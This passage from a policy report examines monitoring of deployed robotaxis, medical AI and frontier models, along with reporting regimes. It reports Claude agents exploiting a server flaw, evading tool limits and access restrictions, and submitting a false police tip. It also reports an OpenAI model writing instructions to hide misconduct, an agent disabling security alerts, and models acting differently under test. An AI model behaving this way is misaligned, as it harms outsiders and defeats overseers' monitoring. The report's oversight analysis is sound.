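A reader of Koopman's article asked whether it would be worth accepting cars that are worse in a few rare situations if they greatly reduce deaths and injuries overall. If the only alternative were to ban the cars, that overall reduction might well be reason enough to accept them. But Austin was asking for much less than a ban. To justify refusing, Waymo would have to show that running the cars near school buses during those hours did more good than keeping them away, and its overall crash rate does not show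 that.

The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers benefit directly from the service, but a child getting off a bus or a worker repairing a freeway may bear some of its risk without ever using it. Under Porter and colleagues' test of reasonable rejection, parents could object to extra danger at the bus stop when Waymo had practical ways to avoid it, even if the same cars made other streets safer.

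### Disclosure, and the contrast with Cruise

Waymo has been more open with regulators about a serious collision than Cruise was in October 2023. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. The car had been travelling at 17 mph before it braked, and the girl had minor injuries. A remote assistant called 911, and the car stayed at the scene until police arrived, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

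Cruise, by contrast, kept quiet about the dragging and lost all its driverless permits in California. In 2026 the same regulator restricted Waymo's driving only on freeways. The cases differ in other ways, including how badly people were hurt, but a regulator that trusts a company's account of a fault can more easily limit its response to the conditions where the fault occurs.

Waymo's openness about the collision does not show how quickly it would report violations that hurt nobody. NHTSA began its school-bus investigation because of a media report, and the most detailed count came from Austin's bus cameras. Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a car break the law. By early December 2025, Atlanta's schools knew of six cases and Austin knew of 20, a difference that may be due as much to Austin's cameras as to how the cars drove.

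## General-purpose models and AI agents in operation

Waymo's cars only drive, and the company can list the roads, speeds and weather in which they may do so. No such list exists for a general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, which may summarise a contract for one customer and write software for another. An AI agent, a model connected to tools such as a web browser, can also act on the outside world. Operators can still follow the loop of claim, indicator, intervention and remedy, but several steps are harder with these systems.

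### What changes without a fixed task

Nobody can test a representative sample of a general-purpose model's uses, because the full range is unknown. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A claim that the model cannot do something may therefore become false when a customer connects the model to a new tool.

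Choosing the exposure for an indicator is also hard. A million conversations about recipes don't show whether an agent submits forms without permission, just as driving on an empty road doesn't show whether a car can detect traffic cones. The developer would need to count only the runs in which the agent came across a form it was not supposed to submit.

A single update can also affect every use of a model at once. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a model, each for a different purpose, and an update improves the results for 9,990 of them but causes serious errors for ten. The developer's average score goes up. If the developer tested the update on 100 of these uses, chosen at random, it would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. Suppliers sometimes update models without notice, in which case an organisation may not know that anything has changed and cannot keep using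 the version it approved.

Several parties share control of an AI agent. The developer trains the underlying model and can change or withdraw it. The company that deploys the agent chooses the agent's purpose, instructions and tools, and a user gives it a particular task. If the agent deletes the wrong files, the developer may have trained it to be too persistent, the company may have given it too much access, and the user may have given it a vague instruction.

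For an AI agent, the closest substitute for an operational design domain is a list of what it may access and change. A company that cannot foresee every task can still decide that its agent may read public websites but not submit forms, and enforce that limit in software.

### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) argued early on for applying safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They acknowledged that no established method existed and that the models' opacity made assurance difficult. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) then tried out Assurance 2.0, an existing method for building a safety case and judging how much confidence it deserves.

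One common type of argument is the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a given harm. Such an argument can go out of date whenever someone updates the model or finds a better way to use it. Researchers have therefore adapted the dynamic safety cases that began in aviation in 2015, and proposed management systems that link claims about frontier models to live measurements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a pipeline with three components:

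1. A builder takes the results of risk assessments and sets out the claims and the evidence they need. It then adds results from testing and monitoring, and updates the case after each round.
2. A validator helps a government body or accredited third party check that the evidence is authentic and that the safeguards still work.
3. A registry stores the validated versions, so that oversight bodies can trace what changed.

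People still have to decide which measurements should reopen which claims. The invented example below shows how a developer might do this for an agent that browses the web.

| Claim | Indicator | Trigger for revision | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a particular dangerous ability. | Score on a test of that ability, repeated after every update and for every new tool | A score above the agreed limit, or a credible outside report | Withdraw the inability argument and restrict access until other safeguards have passed their tests |
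| The agent does not change outside websites without permission. | Unauthorised changes among runs in which it could have made one | One confirmed case | Remove its ability to submit anything, the same day |
| The monitor catches most unauthorised actions. | Number caught out of 100 that testers have planted | Fewer than 90 | Have people review more runs |
| The monitor covers all the agent's activity. | Share of runs that it scans | Anything below 100% | Find the unmonitored route and close it |

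A monitor that catches 95% of unauthorised actions would fail the third test only about 1% of the time, while one that catches 85% would fail it about 90% of the time. These figures hold only if the planted actions are as hard to spot as real ones. The fourth claim is easy to forget, because a monitor can be very accurate on the activity it covers and miss everything else.

Safety cases have spread faster than dynamic safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) organises its argument about misaligned models (those whose behaviour conflicts with their developers' intentions) into eight claims, several with sub-claims. The company publishes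 such reports every three to six months. A regular schedule is better than a single approval, but unless events can also trigger a review, a false claim could stand for months.

### Whether frontier safety cases neglect established methods

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work in safety assurance at the University of York. They mainly object that AI researchers have borrowed the name and diagrams of safety cases but left out much of the work behind them. In their view, the typical argument in a frontier safety case is that a finished model is safe to release because testers could not find a serious problem. Aircraft engineers would not accept that argument. They regard an aircraft as safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and treat the final tests as part of the evidence.

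Feakins and colleagues point to a published template in which a claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Another paper defines catastrophic harm as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when its expected damage reaches that level, and who decides. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

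The team would start by identifying hazards, then remove those it could and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. A named person would accept responsibility for any remaining risk, and the team would keep the record up to date until it retired the system. The proposal's own example covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the search for evidence covers development, release and use after release.

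A defender of the newer approach could reply that established methods assume engineers can specify a system before they build it. If a model's abilities become clear only after training, developers have to rely more on tests of the finished product than they would for an aircraft. Feakins and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI and acknowledge that the field lacks the industry standards on which other safety cases rely. Buhl and colleagues had also briefly discussed safety throughout a system's life. Anthropic's August report partly meets the criticism by including claims about the training process and an appendix on monitoring the company's own use of its models.

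The alternative has weaknesses too. Its main claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", so the example is as narrow as some of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticise. They also suggest that British safety practice can help with harms so severe that multiplying probability by severity gives an infinite risk. Under that practice, a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but it cannot judge this without some estimate of how bad the harm would be.

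Their argument for covering a system's whole life is stronger, and events later in 2026 supported it. Many of the known incidents happened while companies were training or testing models, before or apart from any release to customers.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

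- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool.

ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes one case in which a university's scientific analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in a script and used it to run commands on the server. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

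Anthropic reported in late July that it had stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and begun reviewing transcripts, which record what a model read and did. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included a fourth incident. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator.

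The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is useful evidence, but it does not establish that the search was thorough, because a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might have been harder to find.

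At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it gave police a false tip. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, stating that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The first weakness in the loop was in the claim, because nobody had stated clearly that the agent would leave the sites it visited unchanged. A monitor that checked only for breaches of the written instructions might therefore have let the tip through.

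Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". The site had marked the tip as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic neither controlled nor tested the site's spam filter, so it could not have relied on it.

Anthropic intervened quickly once it knew about the false tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the company stopped the automated testing when it discovered the tip, then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, the suspension removes the exposure before engineers have dealt with every cause. A numerical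 threshold for "reliable", such as the share of planted violations that the safeguards must block, would help outsiders judge whether the company had met its condition for resuming access.

The suspension also makes testing less informative. Offline tests cannot harm a stranger's website, but they provide less evidence about how an agent behaves on real ones, particularly if the model can tell that the environment is artificial.

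Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that rewarded models for working around the restrictions on their tools. It is also extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. ANI reports that new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe actions stopped all the reported cases in tests. That check is worth running, but it is weak evidence that the tools would stop other unsafe actions, because the team knew those cases when it built the tools. Waymo's remedy for earlier incidents, for example, did not stop its cars from entering closed freeway lanes again. Anthropic would need to try its tools on new violations, ideally written by people who had not seen how the tools work.

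The case also shows why an ethical claim needs its own indicator. The practical damage was slight, but the agent invented evidence about a real murder, and the people who ran the site had not agreed to take part in a test. An incident log that ranked events only by financial loss or stolen data would put this one near the bottom. A developer could instead count every time an agent deceives an outsider during testing and set the threshold at zero.

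### What laboratories publish about monitoring

By late 2026 the leading laboratories were publishing far more about their models' behaviour in use than earlier safety frameworks had required. In September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and released six reports under it. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* explains that the company intends to publish even when it has not yet found the cause or a remedy. This warns other developers earlier, but some of the explanations later turn out to be wrong.

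Together, the two companies' disclosures give some idea of how long detection takes.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude gained access to an outside organisation's system | January | August | About seven months |
| Claude submitted the false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| An unreleased OpenAI model added unrelated instructions to summaries of its own work | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days |
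| An OpenAI model used access keys that other people had left exposed online | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days |

The typical delay may be longer, because the table leaves out incidents that nobody has found. The table also cannot show how common such behaviour is, and OpenAI warns against reading its reports that way. The company gave a rate for one behaviour, in which a model's summaries contained instructions to conceal mistakes or misconduct. Its monitors detected this in 2.15% of the summaries they checked while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a reduction of almost 90%, if the monitors were equally good at recognising the behaviour in both models and the tasks were similar.

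OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company gathers evidence about alignment. It runs fixed tests for known problems, such as misleading users, and monitors models during real work. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it applied the instruction to them too. OpenAI also has AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave, and plans to make their findings a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

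OpenAI acknowledges that each method has limits. Monitors miss some misconduct, and a safeguard that blocks an action prevents researchers from learning what would have happened next. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. To compare models fairly, the company removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. For agents, another model imitates the tools' responses, though mistakes in the imitation can reveal that the situation is not real.

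Anthropic combines slower reviews of transcripts with automatic intervention. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers outsiders' misuse of Claude, including hacking operations that the company detected and disrupted over six months. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with specialists who try to defeat a model's safeguards. Kumari adds that much of the industry's testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

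These disclosures are probably far from complete. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) recounts Axios's reporting on a review of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some came from exercises designed to provoke misconduct, many were unsuccessful attempts, and most were not known to have caused harm. Outside evaluators have also found gaps in how laboratories monitor their own agents.

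Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often inadequately. The claim that the classifiers protected the model was false for this group for eleven months, however well the classifiers performed elsewhere.

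### What only the deploying organisation can see

Even a developer that monitored all activity on its own servers would lack much of the information needed to judge whether a use was acceptable.

| What someone needs to know | The developer | The deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed? | Knows what it changed and when | May have to rely on a notice or its own tests |
| Does the same error affect many customers? | Can look for patterns, if it keeps their data | Sees only its own cases |
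| Did the agent have permission to act? | Sees the action, but may not know the organisation's rules | Knows who may approve a payment or open a file |
| Did anyone suffer harm? | Often never learns the outcome | Can check records and complaints |
| Do the people affected consider the use fair? | Cannot tell from transcripts | Can ask them |

Privacy protections can further reduce the developer's share of monitoring. The makers of Grok Build, a coding agent, stopped keeping users' data by default and allow people to run it entirely on their own equipment, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. This protects confidential code, but the developer may never learn of a dangerous action by the agent unless a user reports it. The deploying organisation therefore has to do nearly all the monitoring.

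Suppose a government department uses a supplier's model to help score bids for public contracts. The supplier can test whether an update makes the model better at reading documents in general, but only the department can check whether the model has started to favour long bids over good ones, or ask losing bidders whether they understood the reasons for their scores.

The department could keep 200 past bidding rounds that experts have judged, and run them through each new version before using it. If an update would change the winner in one round in 50, this test has about a 98% chance of revealing at least one change. If it would change the winner in only one in 500, the chance falls to about 33%, so staff would still need to recheck a sample of live decisions.

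The department can run such a test only if the supplier gives notice of updates and keeps the old version available in the meantime. The department should ask for both in its contract, along with a named contact for incidents and a deadline for the supplier to report faults found elsewhere. In return, it could agree to report its own incidents, because what looks like a single odd score in one department may be the supplier's first sign of a fault that affects every customer.

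## What regulators require after approval

A contract gives a deploying organisation only the rights its supplier agrees to. Regulators can impose duties on both parties and act for people outside the contract. The table compares five sets of rules as they stand in December 2026. They are the EU's AI Act, the US order on reporting crashes of automated vehicles, the medical device rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and the British defence ministry's policy on its own AI.

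| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US crash order | US medical devices | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | British defence policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in force? | Mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes | Main scheme planned for late 2027 | Yes, as internal policy |
| What must someone monitor? | Performance and compliance throughout the system's life | Nothing beyond reportable crashes | Complaints and malfunctions | The cars' general safety | Reliability, bias and effects on people |
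| What must they report, and to whom? | Serious incidents, to a national authority | Certain crashes, to NHTSA | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, to the FDA | Safety information, to the transport secretary | Risks, to senior staff in the ministry |
| How fast? | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 5 days, or the following month for minor crashes | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Regulations will set deadlines | No general public deadline |
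| Who can order a change? | The national authority | NHTSA, through a recall | The FDA, through a recall | The transport secretary | The ministry itself |
| Does it cover ethical harm? | Yes, if it breaches laws on fundamental rights | No | Mainly safety | Mainly safety, with some duties to disabled and older passengers | Yes |

For now, the two regimes that cover ethical harm most fully apply little outside pressure, because most of the duties the EU imposes have not yet taken effect and the British ministry supervises itself.

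### The EU's AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override it and stop it safely.

Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

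Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a hiring tool illegally rejected women, the provider would have to report it even though nobody was physically hurt.

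This still leaves out unfair but lawful harm. For example, residents might object that a taxi company makes poorer districts wait longer, even if this breaches no EU law. The deadline is also less strict than it looks, because it starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident. A small hospital needed ten months to collect enough cases to detect the problem in the earlier example of a voice agent that misunderstood a regional accent. Fifteen more days would make little difference, so the monitoring duty in Article 72 matters more than the deadline in Article 73.

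Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected biased advice no more often than fair advice.

The EU postponed most of these duties shortly before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of stand-alone uses. Articles 72 and 73 are outside the postponed chapter, but they also concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

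Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

### American crash reports

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names, currently 106, to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The order also covers more limited systems that steer and control speed while a driver watches the road.

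A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles with automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle had to be towed away. The company must report less serious crashes of these vehicles the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

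The five-day reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash, even if its only source is an unverified allegation in a news story. A late or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

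The order runs until April 2028. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate the clearance it needs to collect the reports. It left the requirements unchanged and said it plans to make them a permanent regulation.

NHTSA is also trying a more flexible kind of approval. In July 2026 it exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight vehicle safety standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* explains that the agency can set the terms on which the cars operate and expand them as the technology matures. This is close to the dynamic certification that Bakirtzis and colleagues proposed.

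### Britain's two approaches

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a company must take legal responsibility for how its authorised cars drive. The transport secretary must monitor the cars' general performance against published safety principles and report on it every year. Those principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a company breaks the rules, the secretary can demand information, impose a fine, order the company to put things right, or suspend the authorisation.

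The Act also creates inspectors who, like the NTSB in the United States, investigate incidents to reduce future risk and do not assign blame. Under another provision, a company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds safety information from them, which is a stronger deterrent than a fine that a large company can easily afford.

Most of the Act concerns safety, but a permit for a driverless taxi or bus service also requires the operator to publish reports on how it meets the needs of older and disabled passengers. The government announced in June 2025 that it would bring in these permits from spring 2026 and the rest of the Act in the second half of 2027.

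The Ministry of Defence has gone further on ethics, but its rules apply only to itself. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires staff to keep reviewing and testing the limits within which an AI system performs reliably, especially when the system learns or moves to a new setting. Staff must also keep looking for bias and unintended harm. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, turned these principles into detailed instructions and made named senior officers responsible for them. Of the five regimes, this one comes closest to requiring dynamic ethical assurance in practice. However, outsiders cannot easily check how well the ministry follows its rules, and secrecy will often prevent the people affected from challenging a decision.

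### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA has traditionally judged a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A significant change normally requires a new application. This requirement can delay useful updates to software that improves through retraining, or discourage the maker from attempting them.

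A predetermined change control plan avoids the second application. The maker submits the plan with the original device, and the FDA reviews both together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides it into three parts:

- a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and says whether people or software will carry it out
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update
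- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The current version of the guidance dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three parts, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

The protocol must state the pass mark before the test. If an update fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the maker must record the failure and leave the device unchanged. Under the 2024 text, makers were also asked to consider whether their data represent patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. This covers one part of fairness, but not whether patients consented to the tool or whether doctors feel free to disagree with it.

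### A lung-scan update

Fibresolve is software that reads CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 other diseases. The FDA authorised it together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update developed under the plan.

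The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If that information is missing, the software goes back to the first version. This precaution is sensible because missing inputs were closely associated with worsening calibration in Kopanitsa's study of hospital systems.

The plan required the new version to meet the original targets for sensitivity (above 30%) and specificity (above 80%). It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version on either measure. The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients, whose scans it had kept out of the training data:

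| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom it correctly cleared, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The new version passed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, well within the limit. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients and, judging from the totals, the new one was right on eight and the old one on two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The test is good evidence that the update did no serious damage and weaker evidence that it helped.

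It is also limited as evidence about current use. The patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, and the maker had already used the same group to get the original authorisation. The update met every condition in the plan, but among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both the original and updated versions identified only 11.8% of those with the disease.

A 10-point allowance could be dangerous if a maker applied it repeatedly. If each update were compared only with the previous version, four updates could each lose nine points of specificity and still pass, leaving the device's specificity 36 points lower. The FDA therefore asks makers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version.

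### What falls outside a plan

The FDA gives hypothetical examples of which changes need a new application. In one, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves the urgent images up the radiologist's queue. The plan lets the maker improve the software's sensitivity and make it work with more X-ray machines. If the maker also trains the software to find collapsed lungs, it must submit a new application, even if the new function is just as accurate.

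In another example, a tool for doctors analyses photographs of skin lesions. The maker may extend it to new smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification, but may not extend it to thermal cameras or offer a version directly to patients. Even a listed change falls outside the plan if the maker cannot follow the agreed test. Selling a device after departing from its plan is generally illegal.

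A plan permits the maker to update the device but, unlike a revision rule, does not require updates. If the software's performance declines, the maker can leave the plan unused without breaching it, although the maker's other safety duties still apply.

European law has a similar mechanism. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that providers can avoid a new assessment for changes they defined in advance, but that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would add change plans to the EU's medical device rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative devices often cannot anticipate the changes they will need.

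### How many devices have a plan

Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers could not explain why so few did, but they found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained one.

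Use of predetermined change control plans is growing in radiology, which accounts for most medical AI. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with these plans by April 2026, of which the FDA had cleared 22 in 2025. The public summaries described planned changes such as retraining, but none described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. Confidential documents may contain these details, but a hospital that buys the device cannot compare them with its own results.

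### Harms below the threshold

Reporting rules work best for sudden, visible events. The American crash order does not require a report when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, drives into a closed lane or blocks an ambulance, unless there is a collision. Yet NHTSA warned developers on 8 July 2026 that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The agency can learn of such events from complaints, the press and its own investigations, but only if somebody notices them.

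Medical AI has the same gap. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after approval, notes that a gradual loss of performance is not a reportable event in the FDA's database. The sepsis model in Kopanitsa's study could therefore have become steadily less reliable without anyone having to report it.

NHTSA replies that near-miss reports would add to companies' workload and that minor incidents rarely give it anything to act on. Its figures support the claim about workload if each event needs its own form. The agency expects 5,425 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, each taking about two hours to report. If near-misses were a hundred times as common, reporting them individually would take more than a million hours a year.

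A monthly total would take much less time. If each of the 67 companies with automated driving systems spent two hours a month reporting its miles driven, near-misses and failures to obey traffic signals, that would add 1,608 hours a year, or about 8% of what the whole scheme takes now, provided that the companies already count these events. NHTSA could then calculate rates, which it cannot do from the crash reports alone because they leave out mileage. The agency replies that the order is an early-warning system that was never meant for comparing companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. But a rising rate is also an early warning, and the agency has to suspect a problem before it asks for mileage.

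### Self-reporting, staff and cost

Companies have an interest in presenting their own incidents favourably, as Cruise did after the San Francisco crash. Some commenters on NHTSA's order wanted independent verification of the reports. The agency answered that checking each report first would delay it, and that it already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. Avoiding delay is a fair reason to accept unverified reports, but the agency could still verify some of them afterwards by auditing a random sample of companies' logs each year.

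The public can check even less, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the driving system, the description of what happened, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. These are among the most useful facts for judging whether a safety case is still valid.

Whether regulators have enough staff depends on what they do with the reports. About three full-time employees could read all 9,574 reports NHTSA expects each year if they spent half an hour on each. Investigating a pattern in the reports takes far longer and requires engineers who understand the software. When NHTSA stopped collecting many reports of minor collisions, it said this would let it concentrate on more serious events, which suggests its capacity for follow-up is limited.

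Crash reporting takes a modest amount of time. NHTSA estimates that it takes 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous rules, or an average of 175 hours each. A small company with three crashes would spend about six hours on its initial reports. Texas's transport department and an industry association questioned the estimates, but even if each report took five times as long, the small company would spend about 30 hours.

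Monitoring and testing cost small firms much more per customer, because some of the cost is the same for a company with ten customers as for one with ten thousand. Fibresolve's maker assembled 300 patients with confirmed diagnoses, which a small firm would struggle to do. Article 72 of the AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring monitoring in proportion to the risks. Regulators could also provide shared test data, which would cut costs for small firms and make their results easier to compare.

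### What drug safety reporting achieves

Supporters of these duties often cite pharmacovigilance, the continuing search for harmful effects of medicines after approval. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Doctors, and now patients, use the scheme to report suspected side effects.

There is good evidence that this kind of monitoring finds problems that trials miss. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the agency later issued a serious warning or safety notice, or the maker withdrew the drug. Individual case reports can be decisive. Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) studied 462 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of side effects, and case reports were the supporting evidence for 71% of the withdrawals.

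In Onakpoya and colleagues' study, the median time from the first report of a harmful reaction to a drug's first withdrawal was six years. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. If each case has a 6% chance of reaching the regulator, 49 people have to suffer the reaction before there is a 95% chance of at least one report.

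Voluntary reporting may work less well for AI than for medicines. A patient who develops a rash after taking a new drug can suspect the drug, but someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool, or whose illness a scan-reading tool missed, may never know that software was involved. Voluntary reports therefore need to be combined with random audits and comparisons between groups, which can reveal hidden errors.

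Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on whether it should accept more uncertainty before approving devices that use generative AI, and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Recalls give some idea of what existing oversight catches. MedTech Dive reports on a study of 950 AI devices in which 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Relying more on monitoring makes sense only if the FDA also requires makers to look for errors that nobody reports.

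### What aviation reporting achieves

Aviation is the better model for near-misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

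The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share safety warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before publishing anything. NASA has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

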